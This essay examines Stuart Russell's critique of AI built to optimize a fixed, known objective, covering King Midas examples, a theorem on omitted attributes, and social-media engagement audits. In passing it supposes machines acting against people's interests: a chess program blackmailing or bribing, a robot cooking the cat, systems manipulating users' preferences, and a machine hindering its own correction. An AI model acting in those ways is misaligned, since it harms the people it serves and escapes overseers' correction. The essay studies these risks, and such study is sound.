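# Stuart Russell's critique of the "standard model" of AI as a message to researchers

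## Stuart Russell and the researchers he addressed

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the best-known textbook on artificial intelligence. Since about 2014 he has argued that his field defined its task wrongly. Under what he calls the standard model, AI researchers build machines that optimize a fixed objective. People choose the objective, the machine treats it as complete and correct, and a better machine achieves more of it. Russell argues that this practice becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable, because people cannot state what they want completely and correctly. He illustrates the danger with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and with gorillas, whose future now depends on a more intelligent species. He proposes instead that researchers build machines that serve human preferences but start out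 uncertain about what those preferences are.

Russell aimed the argument primarily at other AI researchers, some of whom had little patience with talk of AI as a danger. Whether the argument is true is a separate question from whether it persuaded the researchers he wrote it for.

### An insider's record

At school in London, Russell wrote a program that taught itself noughts and crosses, and made himself unpopular by tying up a nearby college's computer for hours, according to Quanta Magazine's interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He studied physics at Oxford and took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, where he began working on the problem of rational decisions in the 1980s. A perfectly rational machine would have to weigh its actions over the entire future of the universe, which no computer can do, and he thought it made little sense for a field to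 define its aim as something impossible. He had therefore already challenged how AI defined its aim before he criticized its approach to objectives, and that first challenge was not about danger.

Russell wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) with Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google. In his interview with Russell in the collection *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford says more than 1,300 colleges and universities use the book. Russell also founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on the alternative he proposes to the standard model.

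Russell's record made it hard for researchers to dismiss him as someone who did not understand the technology. He was also criticizing his own work. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of slides, lists the first three editions of his textbook under the old approach ("objective given to machine") and the fourth under the new one. He was now telling researchers that the definition many of them had learned from his book was wrong.

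Russell's standing does not make his argument sound, and it carried more weight in some parts of the field than in others. In 2020 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked him on its podcast whether his credibility was winning over machine-learning researchers. He answered that he could not speak for the 10,000 deep-learning people at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and suspected that they did not know what the argument was. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was by then the dominant method, and Russell had doubts about it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) forecast that the field would swing back within a decade toward systems built on logic and probability theory, though he conceded that this view was far from universal. Deep-learning researchers may well have seen him as distinguished but from a different school of AI.

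### The vocabulary of objectives

The argument uses several technical terms that overlap heavily, and one of Russell's examples can illustrate them all. In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 podcast interview, he describes a passenger who gets into a taxi and says "take me to the airport".

A driverless taxi is an agent, which in AI means anything that perceives and acts. Russell applies this broad definition to thermostats, corporations and nations.

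An objective is whatever the designers build the agent to maximize or minimize. Suppose the taxi has two routes. The motorway takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, when it jams. The back streets always take 40 minutes. Designers who want the shortest travel time can give the taxi a cost function, which assigns each trip a number for the taxi to keep small. Here that number is the trip's length in minutes. The motorway averages 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes, which is less than 40, so the taxi takes the motorway.

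Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to somebody. Say the flight closes in an hour and the passenger cares only about catching it, so catching it has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0. A route's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.9 for the motorway and 1 for the back streets. The taxi should now take the back streets. Only the objective differs between the two calculations.

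Economists had worked this notion out by the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The person need not actually calculate expected utility. Russell pointed out to Mindscape's host that an eyelid shuts before an approaching finger, just as it would if the brain had done the calculation, though the brain does no such thing.

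In reinforcement learning, a system receives utility in steps, as rewards, and learns by trial and error how to earn the highest total. The designers might give the taxi minus one point for every minute on the road and plus 100 for arriving before the flight closes. With these numbers, the back streets again score higher, with 60 points against an average of 54 for the alternative. Designers usually also discount later points, so that with a discount factor of 0.99, a point one step away counts as 0.99 of a point now. In 2015, researchers were impressed by a DeepMind program that learned within hours to play Atari video games better than people. Quanta Magazine reported that it had only the picture on the screen and the aim of raising the score.

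The reward is part of the training process, and the finished agent need not contain it. Russell told 80,000 Hours that in two of the more popular kinds of reinforcement learning, the agent has no representation of the objective. Training has shaped it to behave in ways that score well.

Loss measures the error in a prediction. Before the taxi can choose a route, it needs a forecast of the traffic, which it can learn to make from records of past trips. A loss function scores each forecast, for instance by squaring the error. If the forecast is 30 minutes and the trip takes 36, the error is 6 and the loss is 36. Training adjusts the forecaster to make the average loss small. Developers of language models such as GPT-3 also begin this way, by training a very large network to predict the next word of a text.

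The term a researcher uses for an objective depends mostly on the discipline. Control theorists minimize costs, statisticians minimize losses, operations researchers maximize rewards, and economists maximize utility.

### How the danger reached researchers in 2014

The public debate about AI in 2014 was framed quite differently. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the press reported their warnings widely.

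In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk that the website Edge published on 14 November, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) said that he respected Hawking and Musk but found their warnings about AI a silly way to express anxiety about technology. Lanier had worked on face recognition and liked the algorithms. He objected to the story around them, which he thought was a religion in disguise, with an end of days and a supreme being. He thought the story also did practical harm, because every few years overpromising led to disappointment, then to lost funding and wrecked careers, a cycle that researchers call an AI winter. If someone built cheap assassination drones, he argued, the drones would be the problem, whether teenagers or an algorithm steered them. He expected badly understood recommendation systems to cause mass incompetence, "as opposed to Skynet from the Terminator movies", where Skynet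 is a computer network that tries to exterminate humanity.

Four days later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long argued for taking the risk seriously, replied with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The institute complained that some of the scientists who joined the discussion had probably not had time to read Bostrom. Even if that is true, Lanier's point about AI winters and careers does not depend on Bostrom's book.

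In the same discussion, Russell took a position between the two camps. He agreed that people had offered many unconvincing arguments for the danger, especially those that extrapolate the growth of computing power or imagine machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. But he thought the sceptics were answering those arguments and ignoring better ones.

The film imagery persisted. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that he refuses interviews until the outlet agrees not to put a Terminator on the article. Fortson found the request a little ironic, since Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt people down. Russell treats autonomous weapons and the loss of control over intelligent machines as separate problems, but he complained to 80,000 Hours that if he mentioned killer robots and existential risk within an hour of each other,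 the media connected them at once. Even professional philosophers who had read his book and talked with him for an hour or two still believed he feared that machines would spontaneously become conscious.

Russell took a psychological view of colleagues who denied that there was anything to discuss. He said that people who are told their work could contribute to the end of the world will seize on the first thought that excuses them from worrying about it. He used to list such thoughts in his talks, each with a rebuttal, but stopped when the list had grown to about 28 and took up too much time. This is one side's account of the other, and it fits Lanier badly. Lanier's reasons concerned engineering practice and research funding, and he had plainly thought about them rather than seizing on the first excuse.

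### The texts, and when the label arrived

Russell had raised the underlying question long before. The first edition of the textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?", which he put there, he told Quanta Magazine, because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about it much. The argument about objectives came later, in these texts:

- November 2014: "Of Myths and Moonshine", his contribution to the Edge discussion. The title alludes to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell was already proposing that the field change its goals.
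- January 2015: an open letter on research priorities, which Russell drafted and signed first. Its central demand was mild: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Thousands signed, among them leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of money from Musk, the 37th signatory. The companion article, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, appeared under the imprint of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the researchers' own society.
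- October 2019: *Human Compatible*, the book-length version for general readers.
- 2020: the fourth edition of the textbook, which Russell himself cites as a 2021 book. He told 80,000 Hours, the day after sending it to the publisher, that the first two chapters now call the standard model wrong and then admit that all the technical material still assumes it.
- Spring 2022: "If We Succeed", an essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which restates the whole case in a few pages.

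Russell made this argument about five years before he began using the term "standard model". In his 2015 answer to Edge's annual question, he wrote that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as "exogenously specified". He meant that the function comes from outside the AI system, so nobody blames the system when the function is wrong. His slides from about 2016, *AI: The Story So Far*, use the same phrase, and near the end he asks whether the field can change the way AI defines itself. His February 2019 slides set out the diagnosis and the remedy in full, but their text does not include the term "standard model".

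In October 2019, Russell put "standard model" in quotation marks and defined it in the New York Times (Russell, 2019). *Human Compatible*, published the same month, also uses the term. By September 2020, Russell had combined the term with his older wording on a lecture slide, which describes the standard model as "machines that optimize an exogenously specified objective". The label therefore seems to date from 2019.

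In 2014 and 2015 Russell wrote mostly of value alignment, the match between a machine's objective and human values, which a researcher could treat as a specialty for someone else to pursue. The change of name shifted the emphasis, because a standard model is something that everyone in a field works within. Russell had written "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI" on his last summary slide that February, making the same point before he had the label.

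## The standard model: what a fixed, known objective means

Russell arrives at the standard model through a definition of human intelligence. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) calls humans intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". Russell writes that researchers have defined machine intelligence in the same way since the beginnings of AI, with "their" in place of "our".

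The change of pronoun matters because a machine's objectives, unlike a person's, are not its own. A more intelligent person gets more of what she wants, but a more intelligent machine achieves more of the objectives its designers wrote down, which may not be what they want. Russell therefore calls the definition perfectly reasonable for humans and says the mistake was applying it to machines.

Researchers had good reasons for the transfer. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes three other aims that the field has pursued: machines that behave like people, machines that think like people, and machines that reason by strict logic. The aim of building machines that act rationally prevailed. It covers reflexes as well as reasoning, and it gives researchers a mathematical standard from which they can derive designs that provably meet it.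 Imitating people offers no such standard, and Russell and Norvig point out that aeronautical engineers do not aim to imitate birds either.

The mathematics treats the objective differently from everything else, however. Let U(s) be the utility of an outcome s, and let P(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to s. The machine chooses the action for which

Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

summed over all outcomes, is largest. The taxi that chose between the motorway and the back streets did this sum. A machine can be unsure about P and learn it from experience, but it takes U as given. According to Russell, AI researchers came to terms in the 1980s with uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions, and went on assuming perfect knowledge of the objective.

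### Four properties in one phrase

Russell does not always describe the assumption in the same words. In his 2022 essay he writes of a "fixed, known objective". The textbook's complaint is about a "fully specified objective". Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum, objects to "a fixed objective specified by humans". Together these phrases contain four separate properties: people supply the objective from outside, it stays the same over time, the machine is certain of it, and the machine assumes that it leaves nothing out. A system can lack any one of them and keep the other three:

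- A chess player who cares about nothing but winning has an objective that is fixed, certain and complete, but nobody supplied it from outside.
- People supply a thermostat's target temperature, and the thermostat acts on that exact number and on nothing else, but the target changes whenever someone turns the dial.
- An airline's booking program may ask whether a passenger prefers the aisle or the window, an example Russell gave to 80,000 Hours. The preference comes from the passenger, may stay the same for years and settles the choice of seat completely, but the program does not know it until she answers.
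- Someone may tell a cleaning robot, once and for all, to clear litter from the floor. The robot can be certain about that instruction without assuming that nothing else in the room matters, and its designers can build it to leave alone whatever the instruction does not cover.

Certainty about an objective is hard to separate from the assumption that the objective is complete. If the cleaning robot allows that something besides litter may matter, it is uncertain about its objective as a whole. But a machine can be uncertain and still assume completeness. For example, a self-driving taxi could be uncertain whether its passenger wants speed or a low fare, but be designed to consider only those two possibilities. It may ask or watch her until it settles on one, but it will never learn that she is afraid of tunnels.

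Russell objects to the assumption that the machine knows its objective completely and with certainty. His alternative keeps the objective outside the machine, since human preferences are, as he puts it, "in us". The simplest version also keeps the objective fixed, so the word "fixed" is a poor guide to what he wants to change. In that version the human has one reward function throughout, and Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems.

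Uncertainty alone is also not enough, because a machine that can learn nothing more about the objective can average over the possibilities and behave exactly like a machine with a known one. Suppose a taxi assigns equal probability to two kinds of passenger. One is in a hurry and values the fast road at 10 and the quiet road at 0. The other gets carsick and values the fast road at 0 and the quiet road at 8. The fast road averages 5 and the quiet road 4, so the taxi takes the fast road, just as it would if its designers had given it those two numbers.

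The equivalence ends once the taxi can ask about preferences. If the annoyance of being asked subtracts 1, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 8, so the unsure taxi asks. The taxi with the averaged numbers has no reason to ask, because no answer could change them. Russell therefore sees the main difference between the two models as whether information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running.

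By this test an ordinary reinforcement learner belongs to the standard model, even if it does not know its reward function in the everyday sense. A program learning an Atari game, for example, does not know at first what earns points, but nothing it experiences could count as evidence that the score was the wrong thing to raise. A "known" objective is one that nothing the machine observes can overrule, whether or not the machine represents it anywhere. Russell told 80,000 Hours that the objective is "the constitution of the machine". He said he could equally train a chess program to lose by rewarding it for every defeat, and it would become extremely good at losing.

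### Costs, rewards, losses and utilities

Russell's claim also covers other disciplines, which have their own words for an objective. A control engineer designs an autopilot to hold an aircraft on course, and an operations researcher looks for the restocking policy that earns a warehouse the most over time. A statistician picks the estimating rule with the smallest expected error. An economist models a shopper who buys what she values most, or designs a tax that maximizes some measure of social welfare. Russell and Norvig called this pattern the "standard model" because they found it so pervasive.

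All four disciplines share the mathematics, but they don't all match Russell's AI researcher equally well. Control theory and operations research fit best. The economist has to work out the shopper's utility function from what she buys, rather than supplying it. The economist chooses an objective on other people's behalf only when designing the tax, and economists argue openly about which measure of welfare to use. The statistician's rule produces an estimate and then stops, so it is a stretch to say it pursues an objective.

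Engineers have minimized cost functions for decades without losing control of their machines, so the assumption of a fixed, known objective cannot be dangerous in itself. Russell agrees, and treats the standard model as an extreme special case of his own model, suitable wherever people can completely and correctly specify what matters within the machine's scope of action. A thermostat, for example, can only switch a boiler on and off, so its owner needs to specify little more than a target temperature.

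The rules of chess define winning, so that objective is also safe, but Russell and Norvig point out that this holds only while the program cannot act beyond the board. A program that could might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent was thinking, and the objective of winning would not penalize either. A self-driving car's objective cannot be fully specified even for ordinary driving. If its only objective is safety, it should stay in the garage, and nobody can say in advance exactly how much risk or jolting its passengers would accept to get somewhere.

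### What the fourth edition changed

In their preface, Russell and Norvig list their treatment of the objective among the things that are new. They write that they previously defined the goal of AI as creating systems that try to maximize expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. Now they "no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known by the AI system". The system may be unsure what the people it works for want, so it has to learn what to maximize and function properly in the meantime. The preface's opening lines contain a smaller change. In the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, they described a field that ran from logic and probability through perception, reasoning, learning and action to its applications. They have now added fairness, trust, social good and safety.

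The printed text is more cautious than Russell's description of it to 80,000 Hours. He and Norvig wrote that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run" and that there is good reason to think it inadequate.

The revision is also incomplete. About a quarter of the book is new and the authors largely rewrote the rest, but the new section on unknown preferences takes up about four of more than 1,000 pages, at the end of a chapter on simple decisions. The search algorithms still start from a known goal and known costs, and Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, from a known reward function. Russell said he and his colleagues hoped to fill the gap over the next few years.

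This is good evidence of how Russell changed his mind, but weaker evidence about the field, because he co-wrote both the old account and the new one. The earlier editions show what hundreds of universities taught their students, which is not quite the same as what researchers believed or did.

### Does the description fit the field?

Many machine-learning researchers would say that they change objectives all the time. A team trains a system, dislikes the result, adjusts the reward and trains again. The objective is fixed only within a run, and the team treats it as uncertain. Russell and Norvig accept that this happens in the laboratory, where the field has done most of its work and researchers can respond to a wrong objective by resetting the system and trying again. They argue that this approach fails once developers deploy capable systems outside it, because a wrong objective then has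 consequences before anyone corrects it.

Russell told 80,000 Hours about an online exchange with Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who directed AI research at Facebook. By Russell's account, LeCun first said that nobody would be so stupid as to put an incorrect objective into a powerful machine. Russell brought up click-through, a measure of how often users click on what a platform shows them. LeCun replied that Facebook no longer used it, and when Russell asked why, LeCun said it had been the wrong objective.

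Russell tells the story as a victory, and it does refute the claim that nobody would be so stupid. But it also shows people noticing a wrong objective and replacing it, which is what researchers say they do. Russell also complained that the social media companies had changed their metrics slightly and kept the same overall approach. The underlying disagreement is about whether the designers or the machine should handle uncertainty about the objective. In ordinary practice the designers handle it by revising the objective, and between revisions the machine acts as if the latest version were correct. This works as long as the harm between revisions is tolerable and the machine cannot obstruct the next revision.

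The most awkward counterexample is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to create. He cites his own 1998 paper on it and one he wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000. The method reverses reinforcement learning, in that a program observes behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. If someone walks up to a cash machine, presses some keys and takes the money, the obvious explanation is that she wants cash. If she then steps back and repeats this in front of a camera, she is probably acting in a film. In the Bayesian version, the program starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates these probabilities as it observes more behaviour.

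Nearly two decades before Russell used the label "standard model", a recognized branch of AI already treated the objective as unknown. Researchers who build robots to work near people had reason to do the same, because such a robot has to guess what people are trying to do before it can help or get out of the way. Russell acknowledged their work to 80,000 Hours, calling it "an independent thread".

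Russell thinks inverse reinforcement learning stops short of what he proposes. In that framework, the program watches someone whose behaviour does not depend on its presence. In an assistance game, Russell explains, the human may set out to teach the machine, and the machine can interpret her actions as teaching. An engineer can also estimate a reward function from demonstrations and then hand the estimate to an ordinary reinforcement learner, which treats it as final, so the machine acts without the uncertainty the engineer had at the design stage. These are fair reasons to say that the method is not yet Russell's alternative, but they do not justify the claim that AI as a whole took objectives as known. His description of uncertainty about objectives as "a surprisingly understudied topic" is easier to defend.

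Classifiers fit the description less well. Developers use a loss function to adjust a spam filter until it makes few errors on a set of labelled emails. The trained filter then labels each email it receives, without pursuing any objective. It does not compare courses of action, and it would do nothing to protect its accuracy.

Russell's remarks to 80,000 Hours about biased systems suggest a partial reply. He regards bias as a failure to specify the objective correctly: developers aim for accuracy on the training data, as is standard in machine learning, without considering the consequences of using the system. The same applies to the spam filter. If its loss function counts every error as 1, losing a job offer in the spam folder counts the same as letting an advertisement through, and few users would agree with that. The developers did supply a fixed objective and treat it as complete. But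 this reply moves the fault from the machine to the people who trained it, and the more alarming parts of Russell's argument depend on a machine that pursues its objective while in use.

Russell expected his colleagues to deny ever having made the assumption. In 2020 he predicted that within a few years everyone would say "of course we always thought that" and nobody would admit to having been wrong. The prediction is hard to test, because a researcher who never believed in fixed objectives would say the same thing as one who had quietly dropped the belief. The field's technical definitions are better evidence than what researchers remember believing. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function and usually a discount factor. The reward function is part of the problem before anyone builds a machine to solve it, and a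 designer who wants the machine to be uncertain about the reward has to add something to the definition.

Russell's description of the standard model is accurate as a claim about the default. The standard methods take the objective as given, and unless developers add one, the machine has no way to discover while running that the objective is wrong. Some systems do have a way to discover this, and others pursue no objective at all. Russell's research programme only depends on the claim about the default. He wants researchers to rebuild search, game playing, constraint satisfaction, planning and reinforcement learning, one by one, without assuming a fixed, known objective.

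## The King Midas problem: getting what was specified

King Midas asked a god to make everything he touched turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, and in the version AI researchers usually tell, he starved.

Russell uses the King Midas story as shorthand for the harm a capable system does when it achieves an objective that differs from what people want. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes him on a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind".

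Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the same warning in a lecture in December 1959. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he urged readers to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns warfare from war games. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

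Wiener was writing about machines that people cannot interrupt in time, because the machines act too fast or do things that nobody can undo. This condition is easy to leave out when retelling his warning, but the factory owner would have been fine if he had found out in the first week.

### The argument, premise by premise

Russell's argument has three premises:

1. Any objective that people write down leaves out things they care about.
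2. A machine that optimizes hard will push the things left out to extremes.
3. The more capable the machine, the worse the damage.

Russell thinks people underestimate how much objectives leave out. He argued this in a debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Lists of human values, he said, contain only what people already argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. Nobody lists the colour of the sky, because nobody is considering changing it, but plenty of people would be upset if somebody made it orange with pink stripes. He thought an objective with a thousand terms would probably still lack another million.

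Russell stated the claim about extremes formally in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k < n of them, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

The usual reason is that most things people value draw on the same limited supplies of money, time, land or attention, so a machine can score better on its objective by taking resources from things the objective leaves out. The machine need not have malice, or any other attitude, toward the things it sacrifices.

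Russell wrote "often", and the claim has exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that it is not obviously true. It probably holds when a system drives some quantity to a value that would never occur naturally, but this is less clear when the system only has to reach a plausible value. For example, a taxi that must reach the airport as fast as possible has a reason to ignore every speed limit, while one that must arrive by six o'clock may not. But as the post's title indicates, some modest-sounding objectives are also dangerous, including keeping a quantity's variation small.

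Conn uses two household robots to show how greater capability makes a designer's omission more dangerous. A robot vacuum cleaner follows a fixed procedure, and if a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet, the robot smears it around the living room. A much more capable robot, asked for a tasty, high-protein dinner in a house without meat, might cook the cat.

### Twelve units and three goods

Suppose a machine divides a town's budget of 12 units among roads, clinics and parks. Each good is worth the square root of what the town spends on it, so spending four units on a good is worth 2 and spending nine is worth 3. The true value of a budget is the sum of the three square roots. The designers forget about parks and write an objective that adds up only the square roots for roads and clinics.

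The town starts by spending 2 units on roads, 2 on clinics and 8 on parks. The machine then moves money from parks to roads and clinics in equal shares. The last column shows the true value if each good is worth the natural logarithm of the spending on it instead of the square root.

| Roads, clinics, parks | Stated objective (square roots) | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
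| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 | 3.41 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | falls without limit |

Parks had more than their share, so the machine at first raises both the stated objective and the true value by moving to an equal split. After that, the stated objective keeps rising while the true value falls, and the town ends up worse off than it started. Anyone who watched only the stated objective would miss the decline.

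With square roots, the harm also comes late. When the machine has taken seven of the parks' eight units, the town is still slightly better off than at the start, and most of the damage comes from taking the last one. A less capable machine that got stuck before taking the last unit would look like a success. This may be why many engineers have good experiences with crude objectives, and it is why those experiences are poor evidence about much stronger optimizers.

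Square roots limit the loss, because a town without parks still has roads and clinics worth 4.90. For something people cannot do without, such as drinking water, the logarithm is a better measure. Suppose the forgotten good is water and the machine cuts it from 0.01 units to 0.0001. The stated objective, now also in logarithms, rises by less than 0.002, while the true value falls by about 4.6. The machine still makes the cut because it raises the stated objective, which does not include water.

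### When any omission is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who both worked at Russell's center at Berkeley, proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. They first showed that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, as the parks do.

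That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the true value ends up below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designers chose to include:

- More of any attribute is always better for people, and the stated objective always rises with each attribute it includes.
- All the attributes compete for a shared, limited capacity, so increasing any of them uses some of it up.
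- The machine keeps optimizing until it has pushed the stated objective as high as it can go.
- For any level of true value, the states that are physically possible and at least that good form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, if the machine changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

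The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, a machine could push some incomplete objective to its limit while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

The town's budget shows what these conditions exclude. With square roots, spending on parks cannot fall below zero, so the last condition fails for any level below 4.90, and the value never drops below that. If each good is instead measured by its logarithm, the omitted good can fall without limit, and all the conditions hold. If the true value were just the total number of units spent, every split would be worth 12, and leaving out parks would do no harm. The compactness condition fails in this case because the town can trade any amount of one good for the same amount of another and be no worse off.

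So the theorem depends on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with some technical restrictions, compactness holds when the value gained per unit of capacity shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. That can happen because people care less about each additional unit or because each additional unit takes more capacity to produce. Both are common. The assumption that everything competes is harder to accept, because some omitted things improve along with the stated objective. For example, a delivery company that shortens its routes to save time also burns less fuel.

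The theorem also applies to a machine that people leave alone, and the same paper shows two ways they could avoid the loss. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably written objective is a real gain. Such a machine is hard to build, since nobody has a full list of what to hold constant. People can also revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including whatever matters most to them at the margin. In the town, they would begin with roads and clinics. They would switch the machine off at 4, 4, 4, the best possible budget, where another unit of any good is worth the same.

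This gives some mathematical support to researchers who say they revise their objectives all the time. The guarantee requires that the machine waste nothing, that it change the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and that it not hinder them when they do. Wiener's condition was much the same. Russell addresses separately whether a capable machine would hinder its own correction, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee.

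### Social media as the everyday case

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can measure revenue easily but can barely measure well-being, so they optimize only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The researchers chose the numbers in this example as an illustration, so the curve isn't evidence about any real platform.

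In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that real social media algorithms rewarded for clicks do best by changing their users so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that people with extreme views are more predictable. In his 2022 essay, he warns more generally, without mentioning social media, that a machine might subtly influence people until their preferences are easier to satisfy, as propaganda already does.

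The claim that ranking by engagement shows people things they would not choose on reflection needs different evidence from the claim that it changes those people.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the first of these on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The platform's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

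Comparing the two sets controls for whom people chose to follow. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of the normal variation among tweets in the chronological feed. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, but they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Only one of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected the algorithm's choices to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but participants reported more of all four emotions.

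PNAS Nexus published the audit (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). It is good evidence that, at least for political tweets on Twitter in early 2023, the measure the platform optimized did not match what its users said they wanted. The audit isn't wholly independent of Russell, since several of its authors worked at Berkeley and one, Anca Dragan, has written papers with him.

The audit recorded how people felt about particular tweets just after reading them. It did not follow those people to see whether they became more extreme or easier to predict, so it does not show that the algorithm changed anyone. Ranking each tweet by predicted reactions also does not obviously involve planning how a user will behave next month. Platforms do compare algorithms by how well they retain users, so a company could select one with unintended long-term effects, but those effects would need separate evidence.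 Milli and colleagues cite studies finding that viewers often reached extremist YouTube videos through outside links and their own subscriptions, although many people had earlier suspected that recommendations led them there step by step.

They also simulated a feed of the tweets that participants said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more of what people already agreed with. One would expect something like this from Russell's sentence about k of n variables, because a better objective still leaves something out, in this case contact with opposing views.

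A later experiment compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological feed with one that gave less weight to unusually prolific users and toxic posts. Northwestern University (2026) reported that the researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months, and that diversifying the feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The problem therefore looks fixable by ordinary means, since a designer who notices the omission can add a term for it.

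A company may not want to add the term. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that platforms earn most of their money from advertising and need people to spend time on the site. An engagement objective may therefore be quite close to what the company wants. Misspecification is a gap between the objective and what people want, so whether this objective is misspecified depends on which people one asks.

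Russell and Pinker disagreed in a similar way about oil companies. Russell, borrowing an idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, described the fossil fuel industry as a machine maximizing a badly designed objective, and said the industry had outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker's explanation was simpler. He said that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Economists call such damage an externality, and their usual remedy is to make the polluter pay. If social media is also mainly a case of externalities, it is weaker support for Russell's claim that the fault lies in how AI researchers define their task.

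### "It would understand what we meant"

Pinker's main objection in the debate was that the stories require both the engineers and the AI to be idiotic. The engineers would have to give an untested system one crude goal and control of the planet's infrastructure, and the system would have to pursue that goal whatever else happened. Even a car is designed for more than speed, with brakes and a muffler. Pinker accepted that a single-goal optimizer would be a menace, but argued that "a super-optimizer that pursued a single goal is self-evidently unintelligent". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related objection to Russell in the New York Times in 2019. She doubted that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence and still lack the common sense to understand what they meant by a request.

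Russell replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. Together, a machine's goals rank possible futures, and that ranking is a single objective that can leave things out. Twitter's algorithm, with its ten kinds of engagement, is a fair example. He thought Pinker was using "intelligence" to mean behaving as we would wish. By that definition, an intelligent machine poses no danger, but nobody has explained how to build one.

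A machine can also understand what people want without being built to serve it. A fraudster may know exactly what a pensioner hopes to do with her savings and use that knowledge to steal them. In the standard model, knowing people better improves a machine's predictions but doesn't change its utility function. Even if the machine with the town's budget predicted perfectly how much people would miss the parks, it would still close them, because its objective gives their regret no weight.

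Pinker had relied on this distinction himself. Earlier in the debate, he cited David Hume's view that reason cannot choose its own goals, and concluded that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. That is a good argument, but it also implies that intelligence does not bring a desire to do what people meant.

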